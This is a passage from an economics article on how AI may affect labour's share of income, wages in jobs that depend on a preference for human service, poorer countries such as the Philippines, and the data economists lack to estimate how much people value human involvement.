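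Trammell also discusses research by Joachim Hubmer, which supports part of each argument. Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. But as the country got richer, labour's share of income fell, because technological advances kept creating new uses for machines.

Trammell's history is more convincing for singers than for teachers and nurses, whose services have taken up a large share of spending despite all the new goods. He says this is because machines couldn't do their work. If he is right, these jobs have not yet had to rely on a preference for humans, and that preference will be tested when a machine can teach or nurse equally well. Even then, he expects it to slow the fall in labour's share of income, which could matter a great deal to someone with 20 years left to work.

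### What the remaining jobs would pay

A job that survives because customers prefer human service may still pay badly. If AI displaces call-centre workers and many of them apply for jobs as waiters and carers, employers can fill those jobs without raising wages. Many displaced telephone operators ended up in lower-paid work. Imas considers a slow repeat of this one of the worse outcomes, because governments respond quickly to a sudden rise in unemployment but may ignore a gradual fall in pay.

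Ozimek proposes a wage subsidy. If customers will pay $12 for an hour of service and nobody will do the work for less than $16, a subsidy of $4 an hour creates a job that wouldn't otherwise exist. This works only if customers place some value on the service. If they would pay nothing for a human, the government has to cover the whole $16, and the job becomes a form of income support. Taxes would have to fund the scheme, which Ozimek thinks a country made rich by AI could easily afford. He describes sharing the gains as a political problem, but it could still be a large one.

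How widely the gains spread also affects the demand for service. If 1,000 households each get an extra $10,000 a year, they can go out to dinner more often. If one household gets the whole $10 million, it can't eat out 1,000 times as often. It can hire a cook, a driver and a tutor, but will probably invest much of the rest. Trammell expects the very rich to compete increasingly over what they own, such as sports teams and space companies, and these would need fewer workers as machines improve.

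Trammell points out that a few stars could hold up labour's share of income while typical wages became a very small part of the economy. A singer with a global audience can earn a fortune from people who want a human performer, but a carer can look after only a few clients a day.

### Poorer countries

Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for more human service. Many poorer countries get their income by selling standard goods and services to richer ones. If AI lets a company in Ohio do this work at home for less, the poorer country loses income just when it needs more to create relational jobs.

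A Filipino call-centre worker who sorts out an American's phone bill mostly sells a result rather than her company, and she will never meet the customer. If the American has more money to spend on human company, he will probably spend it in a local restaurant. To earn a living from that kind of work, she would need customers nearby with money to spend, and one of the main sources of that money in the Philippines is the call-centre industry, which AI threatens.

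People in poor countries seem to want more services as they get richer. Comin and colleagues' model gives an income elasticity for services of 1.29 in Tanzania, higher than in the Netherlands, but many Tanzanians lack the income to buy more services.

Cheap AI could also raise incomes in these countries, which may adopt it quickly, just as Nigeria took up mobile banking faster than Germany. Imas thinks this is more likely if freely available models stay only a few months behind the best ones. Trammell suggests that governments or citizens in poorer countries buy shares in companies that stand to gain from AI, so they receive some of the profits even if they lose the work. Imas says economists, including himself, have given these countries far too little attention.

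### The data that are missing

Imas told Patel that economics needs "a Manhattan Project for data". Nobody has good estimates of how demand for most services responds to prices and incomes, or properly tracks which jobs are appearing and disappearing. He also considers the O*NET database outdated and poor.

Above all, he wants to know what customers would pay to keep a human in a particular part of a service. Conjoint analysis is one way to find out. People choose between versions of a product that differ in price and other features. A clinic could offer one visit done entirely by machines for $60, and another for $80 in which a doctor explains the diagnosis and answers questions. If half the patients chose the second, the typical patient would value the doctor's part at about $20. That part of the job could then survive even if AI took over the paperwork and the diagnosis. The choices would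 have to involve real money, since people who say they would pay less for a story written by AI don't necessarily do so.

Researchers could then compare households with different incomes. If those with $40,000 a year spent $2,000 on human involvement of this kind, and those with $120,000 spent $8,300, the income elasticity would be about 1.3, as in the last row of the earlier example. Trammell's objection would still apply, because researchers surveying today's households can only ask them to choose between a human and the things machines can already make.
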